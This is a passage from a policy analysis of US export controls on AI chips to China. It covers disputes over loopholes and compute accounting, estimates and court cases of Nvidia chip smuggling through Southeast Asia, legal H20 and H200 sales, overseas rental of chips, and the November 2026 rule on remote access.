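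AI Frontiers found similar problems with the HBM rules of December 2024. Officials had signalled for nine months that controls were coming, and left about a month between the announcement and the deadline. In that month, Chinese companies reportedly bought 7 million stacks from Samsung. Washington also left CXMT, China's main memory maker, off the Entity List after Japan lobbied on behalf of Tokyo Electron, which depends heavily on Chinese orders. In November 2025, as part of trade talks with Beijing, the Bureau of Industry and Security suspended for a year another rule that would have extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies owned by listed firms.

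The article concludes, "Every loophole grants China another opportunity to close the technological gap." It recommends listing CXMT, giving much less notice of new rules, paying whistleblowers and increasing the bureau's budget. It also proposes that officials set the limits by regularly checking what China can make in large quantities and restricting only what is better. Nvidia could then still sell China chips that Chinese companies could match, and the limits would rise as China improved.

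People who hold this view expect China to progress where the controls have gaps. Patel and colleagues forecast that, if the restrictions did not change, Huawei and SMIC would have a true 5 nm chip in 2025 or 2026. SMIC's N+3 process arrived by then, but TechInsights found it less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Washington had tightened its rules a month after the forecast, which could explain the miss, but making 5 nm chips without EUV could also be harder than Patel and colleagues thought. A newer, separate prediction in AI Frontiers is that CXMT has probably bought enough equipment to last through 2026 or 2027 and will then struggle to expand.

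Supporters of the controls can use this reasoning to excuse any result, blaming a loophole if China advances and crediting the controls if it doesn't. The reasoning becomes testable when someone names the loophole in advance, as Patel and colleagues did with the DUV machines.

### Counting chips misleads

A total in H100e tells us the number of chips and their peak speed. What a developer gets out of them depends on two more things:

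useful work = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak speed reached ÷ operations needed per task

A country can do more with the same chips if it connects them better or designs more efficient models. Jensen Huang suggested that China could make up for weaker chips by connecting many more of them. ChinaTalk objected that weak chips on slow networks, scattered among many owners, cannot together train a frontier model. Leon Liao's *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment* responds that Huawei is connecting its chips better.

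Liao accepts most of the technical points but thinks the comparison should be "system vs system" instead of "chip vs chip". In an ordinary cluster, chips exchange data quickly within a server and more slowly between servers, so they spend time waiting. Huawei tries to reduce this waiting with UnifiedBus, a network that uses optical links to connect hundreds of chips so that they share memory and behave more like one computer. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910C chips, while Nvidia's competing GB200 NVL72 connects 72 GPUs. The Huawei system has about 1.7 times the peak arithmetic speed and uses nearly four times the power.

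That would be a poor choice for most buyers who could choose freely. But Liao points out that a Chinese company under export controls is comparing a system it can get with one it may not be able to get. According to Geopolitical Monitor, Beijing can tolerate the power consumption because its immediate goal is compute that Chinese companies design and make themselves. Liao also expects inefficient systems to improve with use, as engineers find the faults and the software matures. Domestic substitution, he writes, "begins by being usable, then improves through demand". This is close to the CSIS argument about customers, and Liao says outright that the controls are helping Huawei obtain a market.

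More efficient models would also help China. Halving the operations needed to train or run a model has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. However, American developers can use the same techniques on their larger stock of chips, so efficiency does more to help China reach a fixed level of ability than to help it catch up with them. A fixed level may be enough for many businesses. Jia Zijian, the founder of a Chinese education company, told AFP that the tighter restrictions had hardly affected firms that build AI into their products, The Korea Times reports.

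McGuire replies to the system argument that Huawei can't make many of these systems, since each one uses so many chips. A better network also can't make a chip run faster than its peak speed. Blablová and Rahman report that developers find Huawei's software prone to bugs and crashes. Many Chinese teams have used Ascend chips to run models and saved their Nvidia chips for training.

Liao concedes much of this. He says that nobody has yet shown that Huawei's largest systems are stable over long periods, and that "roadmaps are not actual training results". His view would be supported, he says, if Huawei's systems trained large models without breaking down, developers moved to them at lower cost, and real customers kept them busy. Geopolitical Monitor expects less, predicting that Huawei's planned systems will do well at inference while Nvidia keeps its lead in training. Alibaba's chief executive,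 Eddie Wu, says the company is training its next Qwen models on its own chips. Independent evidence of this would support the more ambitious prediction, although the chips aren't Huawei's.

### Five questions that divide them

McGuire, the CSIS authors and Liao all accept that the controls have made advanced chips harder to get in China, at least for now. The disagreements are over five questions.

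1. How much leaks? By the Institute for Progress's estimate, rented and smuggled Nvidia chips supply nearly half of China's AI computing power, Korea JoongAng Daily reports. Miller sees the renting as proof of how much China needs foreign chips, while Patel and colleagues would probably see the total as proof of weak enforcement. It is also awkward for the CSIS authors, because companies that can still rent Nvidia's chips are not yet captive customers of Huawei. If the rule of November 2026 holds, their argument will get a better test.

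2. Can China make its own chips? McGuire thinks it can't make nearly enough, and the CSIS authors think it is learning to. Liao would settle for weaker chips, but he needs more of them, so his argument depends on SMIC's output as much as McGuire's does. The Ascend chips already in use don't settle the matter, since many contain TSMC dies and Korean memory.

3. Does scarcity hold back China's models? Researchers in both countries put the best Chinese models roughly six months behind the American ones, Mint reports. Someone who expected the controls to keep China years behind will see that as failure. Someone who thinks China would otherwise have drawn level will see six months as what the controls bought. Distillation confuses things further, because a model that learned from an American one reveals less about the compute available to its developer.

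4. Would China's industry have grown as fast without the controls? Beijing began its largest programme of chip subsidies in 2014, and Huawei lost access to TSMC in 2020, so growth after October 2022 does not by itself show that the chip controls caused it. The CSIS authors answer that years of subsidy had produced disappointing demand for the more advanced Chinese products. The difficulty is that nobody can observe a China that Washington left alone.

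5. Was this embargo strict enough to be a test? For most of the period Washington let Nvidia sell China chips designed to fit the limits and let Chinese companies rent stronger ones abroad. Only one American export-control officer covered Southeast Asia. The Trump administration also authorised the sale of almost 900,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House committee data in the Romanian report *Cum a avut acces China la cipurile Nvidia pentru inteligența artificială*. Patel and colleagues would say that such a record tells us little about what a strict embargo could do. The difficulty with that answer is that many of the gaps exist because allied governments, exporters and trade negotiators wanted them. They would want them in a stricter embargo too.

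## How many chips were smuggled into China

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, so the several estimates are extrapolated from indictments and investigative journalism. The most detailed, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), gives a median estimate that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate equals about 3% of the world's AI compute and roughly a third of China's.

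"Smuggled" here means that someone physically moved the chips into China in breach of US controls. Chips that Chinese companies rented abroad, usually legally, don't count.

### From a lawful sale to a Chinese buyer

Most known cases begin with a lawful sale. A server maker, such as the American companies Dell and Supermicro, builds Nvidia's chips into servers and sells them to a customer outside China. The customer later diverts the servers to China, often after promising the seller that it would keep them.

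The customer is usually a front of some sort. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, distinguishes shell companies from real cloud companies. A shell company buys fairly small quantities from resellers and re-exports them. A cloud company can buy in bulk directly from server makers and re-export only part of what it buys, using the rest of its business as cover.

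The headline figure for a smuggling case can be several times what reached China. The owner of Hao Global, a shell company near Houston, pleaded guilty in a scheme to smuggle $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). Prosecutors said that the company had almost no assets and had received more than $50 million from companies and people with ties to China. Investigators seized some of the chips and stopped about $100 million worth from leaving. Based on the plea agreement, Epoch AI counts only the 1,776 chips that probably arrived.

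Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand repeatedly appear as transit points for smuggled chips. Prosecutors in California accuse two people behind ALX Solutions of sending more than 20 shipments to freight forwarders in Southeast Asia while the money came from China and Hong Kong, according to The Decoder's *Two face trial for exporting Nvidia AI chips*.

In a Singapore case that began with an anonymous tip-off, prosecutors allege that executives of the Aperia Group told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that one of the group's companies would be the final user of the servers it bought (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chips case*). The alleged offence is fraud against the suppliers, so prosecutors don't have to show that anything reached China. They say only that the servers may have contained Nvidia chips. By November 2026 they had charged five people and six companies, and the next hearing for the newest defendants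 is on 4 January 2027 (Fakti, *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*).

The trade is much more open inside China, because Chinese law does not forbid selling the chips. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. CNAS researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. They called that figure patchy and probably unreliable, since sellers can overstate their stock and two sellers can advertise the same servers.

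### Supermicro and Megaspeed

Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the compute on Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. One has led to a guilty plea, but no one has been charged in the other.

In March 2026, the US Department of Justice announced charges against Yih-Shyan Liaw, who co-founded Supermicro and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan, and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor (*Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that brokers sent most of the servers it ordered for the defendants on to China.

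The $2.5 billion is the value of what the company bought. Prosecutors gave a figure for the diversion only for a few weeks of April and May 2025, when at least $510 million worth was diverted, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*.

The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to conspiring to violate export controls, commit smuggling and defraud the United States, and to obstructing justice. Prosecutors had accused him of helping to set up dummy servers for a government inspection after the real ones had gone to China. His plea establishes his own part in a conspiracy, but not the $2.5 billion figure or any wrongdoing by the other two men.

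Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang is a fugitive. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* said Liaw's trial would begin on 2 November 2026, but Ron Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026) reported a delay to March 2027. Tom's Hardware also reported that the servers went to Alibaba, which denies receiving them.

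Supermicro is not a defendant. Its *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) calls the alleged conduct a breach of company policies. In August, after an independent review, the company said its current senior management had not known of the scheme, according to UA.News' *In the US, Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*.

Megaspeed sells cloud computing from data centres in Malaysia. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, by November 2025, and that Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI's entry for the company is the remaining 50,000. These chips are not necessarily in China, since they could be in storage, in transit or at an unlisted site.

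PTI's *Chinese National Charged In Singapore Played Key Role In Megaspeed* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that some Megaspeed servers went to a technology company in Shanghai in violation of US controls. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing, hired an American law firm in November 2026 to count its chips, and that Malaysia's prime minister said there was no evidence the hardware had left his country. The US Commerce and Justice departments confirmed a criminal investigation the same month but announced no charges, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

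A rack of 72 Blackwell chips turned up in a Shanghai data centre. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that built it, said on 30 November that it had sent the rack to a Malaysian customer as a sample in late 2025. Gigabyte has not named the customer, but financing documents connect the rack to a site associated with a former Megaspeed executive, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). If each chip counts like a B300, the rack amounts to about 165 H100e. This is good evidence that recent chips reach China, but it tells us almost nothing about how many do.

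### Correcting the list of allegations

Epoch AI's full list covers about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents. The table shows the largest entries and their legal status as of December 2026.

| Alleged case | H100e on Epoch AI's list | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Servers from Supermicro | about 141,000 | One guilty plea, one defendant awaiting trial, one fugitive |
| Megaspeed | about 111,000 | Criminal investigation, no charges announced |
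| Aperia and Li Ming, Singapore | about 15,600 | Fraud charges, case continuing |
| Three brokers interviewed by journalists | about 9,200 | Press reports |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | Guilty plea |
| ALX Solutions | about 1,600 | Two people charged in 2025 |

The list could be too long, because some allegations may be false and some diverted chips may never have reached China. It could also be too short, because some smuggling has escaped notice. Epoch AI corrects for both:

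smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that is true and reached China ÷ share of all smuggling that has come to light

For Supermicro, it assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of servers went to China. For Megaspeed, it assumes that between none and all of the 50,000 missing chips did. It then applies a general discount, assuming the reporting is about 80% accurate.

A rough calculation uses the middle of each range. Supermicro's 141,000 H100e become about 106,000, Megaspeed's 111,000 become about 55,000, and the other cases add about 30,000. The total falls to about 153,000 H100e after the 20% discount. This is close to the result of Epoch AI's Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for every uncertain input.

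| Assumed share of smuggling detected | Implied total, rough version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million H100e |
| 25% | 610,000 H100e |
| 60% | 255,000 H100e |
| 80% | 190,000 H100e |

Epoch AI's median estimate by this method is 530,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Varying only the detection rate moves the estimate across almost all of that range.

The detection rate is the input with the least evidence behind it. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25%, partly because researchers have estimated that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud. It expects chips to be easier to detect than some other contraband, since catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. That is sensible, but nobody has measured the rate for chips. Epoch AI also gives two different 90% intervals, 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a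 footnote. The medians are nearly identical, so the discrepancy mostly affects the low end of the smuggling estimate, which in a rough calculation is 190,000 H100e at 80% detection and 255,000 at 60%.

If 25% of smuggled chips were detected, about 460,000 H100e went undetected. That would take about five more operations on the scale of the Supermicro case, or more than 200 deals of 2,000 H100s each. Five operations that large seem hard to miss, since a company that buys billions of dollars' worth of servers tends to attract attention. But officials had stopped Supermicro's shipments to the Southeast Asian buyer long before the public heard of it, so prosecutors may know of other large cases that aren't public yet.

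The division also magnifies any mistake in the list. With a divisor of 25%, each H100e that Epoch AI accepts as smuggled adds four to the total. If every missing Megaspeed chip turned out to be in Malaysia, the rough estimate would fall from 610,000 to about 435,000 H100e.

### Counting from the Chinese market

Epoch AI made a separate estimate based on sales in China. It multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells, then raised the result to account for companies that arrange their own smuggling.

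Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 sellers for 2024, following CNAS, and between 20 and 200 for 2025. Each might move from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The 2024 ranges imply medians of about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips per seller, which would make 120,000 chips a year. But a seller at the top of the range moves as many chips as seven or eight typical ones, so a few large dealers can raise the total a great deal. Epoch AI allowed for even larger volumes between April and July 2025, when Washington had stopped sales of the H20. The Financial Times reported that a single dealer, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million worth of chips in that period.

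Epoch AI assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers. The result is a median of 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI averaged the simulated results of the two methods, giving more weight to the alleged cases, to get its headline figure of 660,000.

The headline interval is narrower than that of either method, and its lower end of 290,000 is higher than both of theirs. This would be justified if the two methods made unrelated errors, but the methods overlap somewhat. Both rely on what reporters found in the same two years, and Epoch AI concedes that some of the servers the Financial Times saw on sale may be the ones in the Supermicro indictment. The wider intervals probably reflect the uncertainty better.

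### Other estimates and the trade records

| Estimate | Years | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | roughly 20,000 to 800,000 chips |
| ChinaTalk | through 2025 | 452,000 H100e | 193,500 to 1.3 million H100e |
| Epoch AI | through 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e |

Epoch AI's total is almost 50% higher than ChinaTalk's, but much of the gap comes from different assumptions about which chips were smuggled. The difference in the number of chips is smaller. Epoch AI estimates that 466,000 were smuggled over the two years, while CNAS's figure for 2024 and ChinaTalk's for 2025 add up to 378,000. Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each equivalent to more than two H100s. The Supermicro indictment and the Financial Times both support a large share of Blackwells.

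The three estimates roughly agree, but this is only limited evidence that they are accurate, because two of them rely partly on the third. ChinaTalk used CNAS's median for 2024 unchanged, and Epoch AI used CNAS's ranges for sellers and their sales. The estimates also change as news comes out. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 H100e to 312,000 after the Supermicro indictment.

Trade records provide a check that is independent of news reports and prosecutions. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smugglers would produce such a gap if they hid shipments from Malaysian customs but declared them in China, where the trade is legal. At Epoch AI's prices for the Supermicro servers, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e.

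Part of the gap may have ordinary explanations. Two countries can record the same shipment differently, for example if it travels through Hong Kong. Customs categories are also broad, and Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia* points out that the Taiwanese heading for computer systems covers cheap laptops as well as AI servers. Taiwan's exports to Malaysia under that heading rose from $402 million in March 2024 to $1.9 billion in March 2025, but Malaysia was building data centres and buyers were hurrying to beat the diffusion framework's deadline. The $3.2 billion gap is better evidence of smuggling than the surge, because new data centres in Malaysia don't explain why China recorded the arrival of servers that Malaysia never recorded as leaving.

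C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, also searched government records. It counted only chips named in documents from a six-month period, and it thinks its findings "almost certainly understate" the real volume. If that is right and most of the Malaysian gap is real, the lowest estimates look too low. Neither source helps much in judging the highest estimates.

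### What enforcement changed in 2026

The United States now prosecutes far more chip smuggling than it used to. In November 2026 the Commerce and Justice departments counted 17 defendants in six semiconductor investigations under the Trump administration. The defendants include three people charged soon after the Supermicro indictment with trying to send servers to China through a company in Thailand. Nvidia told CRN (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*) that the would-be smugglers had failed its checks and received no GPUs from it. That suggests the checks worked on those buyers, but Megaspeed belonged to Nvidia's partner programme and had priority access to its newest chips.

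Asian governments have acted too. Malaysia has required permits since July 2025 to export American AI chips or ship them through the country. Customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport seized 72 servers in June 2026 (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*) and another 30 in October. They suspect that one syndicate was behind five smuggling attempts (Associated Press, *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls*, 2026). Together, the two seizures were worth about $25 million, which is little compared with the billions in the trade gap. Taiwanese prosecutors have indicted nine people over smuggled B300s.

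The largest change came on 19 November 2026, when the US rule on renting computing power took effect. The rule also requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, which US officials consider to have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Buyers headquartered in the US are exempt if the exporter reports the sale, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Officials can now review a buyer before the chips ship, whereas previously they might have learned of the buyer only after the chips had disappeared. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause AI server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries.

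Washington was slow to act against Megaspeed. The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024 and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that several agencies had wanted to put it on a list of suspected smugglers. Senator Maria Cantwell has asked why Commerce did not act on a classified warning in May, according to UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports*. Limited funding is part of the difficulty. The Bureau of Industry and Security had about $55 million a year for enforcement, while CNAS calculated in 2025 that smugglers had probably made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases.

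Officials could also track the chips after the sale. CNAS proposes software that would let owners prove that a chip is not in China, and the US government has reportedly hidden trackers in some shipments, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Nvidia opposes built-in tracking and remote kill switches because attackers could exploit them. This objection applies more strongly to a kill switch, which could disable a hospital's computers, than to software that only reports a location.

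### Whether smuggling defeats the controls

CNAS judged that smuggling significantly undermines the controls. Some people go further and call the controls useless, and Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute lends that view some support. The estimate is about as much compute as xAI, a leading American developer, had at the end of 2025. The smuggled chips would be enough for several clusters of 100,000 H100s, each large enough to train a model on the scale of Grok 4. If the aim was to keep China from training any model at that scale, smuggling alone may have been enough to defeat it.

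Smuggled chips can form a large cluster only if somebody gathers enough of them in one place. Many of the reported sales are too small for that. One Chinese seller told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000. The big diversion schemes could have supplied much larger clusters, but prosecutors have said little in public about the final buyers. Nvidia refuses to support or update diverted products, and ChinaTalk considers it an open question how well other engineers can keep a large cluster of them running.

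Smuggling is also expensive. Epoch AI estimates that black-market prices are about one and a half to two times what the manufacturer charges. In one case, servers that cost about $50 million sold for $103 million, so the buyer got about half as much compute for the money. However, CNAS cites a September 2024 Financial Times article whose headline claimed that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, which seems inconsistent with a severe shortage at the time.

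Relative denial depends on how China's supply compares with what Chinese companies would have bought if the trade had been open. They spent almost $18 billion on the weakened H20 between its introduction in 2024 and the halt in April 2025, which suggests they would have bought far more than 660,000 H100e if Nvidia could have sold them its best products at normal prices. How much more is unknown, but by this measure the controls reduced China's supply despite extensive smuggling.

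Epoch AI estimates that smuggled compute tripled from 159,000 H100 equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. Newer chips explain part of the rise, and the halt in H20 sales gave Chinese companies another reason to buy on the black market. Epoch AI thinks the recent arrests may have reduced smuggling since then, but it has not made an estimate for 2026.

Smuggling may also have become less necessary. In the six months to May 2026, Washington authorised the sale of almost 900,000 chips to China, nearly twice as many as Epoch AI estimates were smuggled in the previous two years. The authorised chips have not necessarily been delivered.

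## Legal sales and rented computing power

Chinese companies could also get American computing power without smuggling it. They bought weaker chips that Washington allowed and rented stronger ones in other countries. Governments could stop either supply at short notice, and did so several times between 2024 and 2026.

### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the October 2023 export limits, and Chinese companies bought almost $18 billion worth of it before April 2025. Epoch AI counts these chips as equivalent to about 220,000 H100s. Since an H20 has about 15% of an H100's arithmetic power, the companies bought nearly 1.5 million chips at roughly $12,000 each. Per unit of peak arithmetic speed, that is more than four times the price of a B300, which Epoch AI assumes sells for $40,000 per chip.

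The H20 was a better purchase for inference than for training. Measured by memory bandwidth, the same chips were equivalent to at least 1.4 million H100s. How much computing power Washington allowed China to buy therefore depends heavily on whether the buyers wanted the chips for training or inference.

In April 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and sales stopped. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, largely for stock and orders it could no longer use. The US government agreed to allow sales again in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue from them. But by then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20, and China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip, which Nvidia denied. In November, Nvidia told investors it had sold only about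 $50 million worth of H20s in the latest quarter.

### The H200

The H200, which President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell to China, has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20. Trump said that the government would take 25% of the revenue. The bureau published its conditions on 15 January 2026 in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). An applicant for a licence has to show, among other things, that:

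- total shipments of the chip to China and Macau will be no more than half of what American customers have received for use in the United States
- the sale will not delay American orders or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users
- the buyer will check its own customers, so that organisations barred from buying the chips cannot use them remotely

Exporters must also give the bureau lists of remote users, according to Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. An American laboratory with no financial interest in the sale must test every shipment in the United States, so chips made in Taiwan must pass through the United States on their way to China.

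Beijing added restrictions of its own. In January 2026, the press reported that Chinese customs authorities were refusing the H200 and, two weeks later, that Beijing had approved a first batch for a few large internet companies.

Washington had authorised almost 900,000 chips for Chinese buyers by May. If they were all H200s, they would provide about as much computing power as Huawei's whole planned output for 2026. It is uncertain how many arrived. In November 2026 Nvidia said it was "no longer shipping" chips including the H200 to China, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*.

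Washington and Beijing both limited this trade, but for different reasons. Washington feared what Chinese developers would do with the chips in the short term, while Beijing feared that Huawei and other domestic suppliers would lose orders. A single shipment of H200s could both help the developers and take orders from the suppliers, so Beijing's reluctance is poor evidence that its developers didn't need the chips. McGuire's explanation, that Beijing was bargaining for better chips, is also possible, and the sales record doesn't show which motive mattered more.

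Low legal sales after mid-2025 don't show that American denial worked, because Beijing itself blocked some purchases. Washington also can't count on keeping China dependent on Nvidia by selling it more chips, as Huang hopes, because Beijing can refuse them. Mike Kuiken, vice chair of a commission that advises Congress on China, says Chinese leaders have already decided they cannot depend on foreign technology, according to the Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*.

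### Renting chips abroad

Chinese developers still wanted Nvidia's best chips, and they could rent them abroad instead of importing them. A cloud company in Malaysia, for example, might buy Nvidia servers, install them there and rent several thousand chips to a Chinese developer for several months. The developer's engineers would log in from China, copy their code and training data to the servers, run the job and copy the finished model back.

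Export controls apply to goods, software and technology, and the bureau had advised that a company providing computing capacity sends its customer none of these, according to *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale. The October 2023 rule required a licence to export advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not say whether that included a data centre that rented out time on its chips, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. A Chinese company could therefore apparently rent an H100 in Malaysia, though it needed a licence to own one there. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the largest importers of advanced AI chips.

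Washington may have had reasons to let Chinese companies rent computing power. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, suggests that renting let officials see what Chinese technology companies were doing, preserved American companies' market share and gave Washington something to withhold later. Cutting off a rental is much easier than recalling chips already in China.

The controls were inconsistent. Washington limited how many H200s could go to China and who could log in to them. But no rule capped how many of the more powerful Blackwell chips a Chinese company could rent abroad, as *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* pointed out.

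The same essay explains why the amount is so hard to estimate. Researchers can add up the chips China makes and imports, but cloud providers don't publish how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers and, as far as the essay's author knows, don't tell the US government either. The best available figure is an Institute for Progress estimate from October 2026, reported by Hürriyet Daily News, that overseas rentals could supply roughly a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. If that total includes the rented chips, rentals would equal half of the compute inside China. The newspaper doesn't give the method or a range, and the forecast predates the November rule, so it is only a rough guide to what the rule might take away.

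Rented chips probably matter more than their share suggests, because the best Chinese laboratories have relied on Nvidia hardware for the heaviest early stages of training. According to Paul Triolo, a consultant cited in Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres, while other developers combine Nvidia and domestic chips.

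### The rule of November 2026

BIS (2026) announced the new rule on 15 November, days after Huang briefly resigned over his relationship with the former Megaspeed executive. According to the announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing it. The rule took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, so it binds companies while the bureau is still collecting comments.

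Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a seller needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad if the seller knows that the data centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. BIS decides applications case by case.

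The limit is 12 million "aggregate TPP", the sum of the TPP scores of all the advanced chips to which such companies have access at one data centre. An H100 or H200 scores 15,824, so:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

The Vanguard USA and others report this limit as a rounded 750 H100s. It allows only about 330 of the newer B300s, which score at least 36,000 each. The limit is tiny by the standards of frontier training. At peak speed, 758 H100s would need about 21 years to perform the operations in Grok 4's training run. WilmerHale notes that the AI Diffusion Rule, which the new rule formally rescinds, would have set the limit on small orders exported without a licence more than twice as high.

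An operator can't avoid the limit by dividing one large cluster between neighbouring buildings, because the bureau counts "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites that share resources and workloads over a network as a unified whole. Building an American chip into a foreign server doesn't help either, because the usual exemption for foreign products with little American content doesn't apply.

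The rule also applies to a chip after its sale. If a Malaysian data centre buys chips to serve local banks and later rents them to a Chinese developer, the bureau treats the change of use as a transfer, even though no chip has moved. The operator then needs a licence, even if another company imported the chips. American companies that run data centres abroad are not exempt.

The one exception is for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which products or videos to show a customer. The system must do nothing else and cannot generate new content. The exporter must report the arrangement to the bureau.

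#### Checking the customer's customers

A chip seller usually knows which data centre it is supplying, but not who rents the computers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that under the rule, the bureau expects sellers to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including whether Chinese owners control them directly or indirectly. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the seller must resolve the doubt before shipping. WilmerHale's stricter reading is that the rule presumes in that case that the seller knows of a violation.

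The duty also covers indirect access. It would apply, for example, if a Singaporean company with no Chinese owners rented the chips and trained a model for a Chinese customer. Sellers may have to ask their customers about contracts that the sellers have never seen and whose parties have no obligations to them.

#### Five more countries

The separate licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies whatever the buyer wants them for. Suppliers that use the exemption for American buyers must report to the bureau every month. The Commerce Department can add countries to the list, and it threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and other penalties. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a separate licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals among approved companies.

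The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in some third countries to show that their foundry orders are legitimate. Holland & Knight expects it to immediately disrupt unapproved designers in Israel.

#### Ninety days

Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies must get a licence within 90 days of 19 November to continue. The bureau's guidance of 1 December set the deadline at 17 February 2027. Operators who miss it "face future export restrictions". The rule does not define "significant" for this purpose, although the bureau seems to mean the same 12 million limit. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says it is unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days.

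In the bureau's view, some of those arrangements may have been illegal all along. It now says that the 2023 restriction already applied where a Chinese company bought the chips or used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it invites companies that broke the restriction to disclose this voluntarily. A National Law Review article mocks this as a retroactive prohibition, and Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past deployments "contestable". Those claims give operators a reason not to apply for a licence, since an application could draw attention to earlier contracts.

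The bureau's authority is uncertain as well. It had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it power over cloud services, but Congress did not pass the bill. WilmerHale doubts whether existing law supports every part of the rule. The bureau's best defence is probably that it regulates the chips, not the renting itself, which would explain why the rule treats a new customer as a transfer of hardware.

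### First effects

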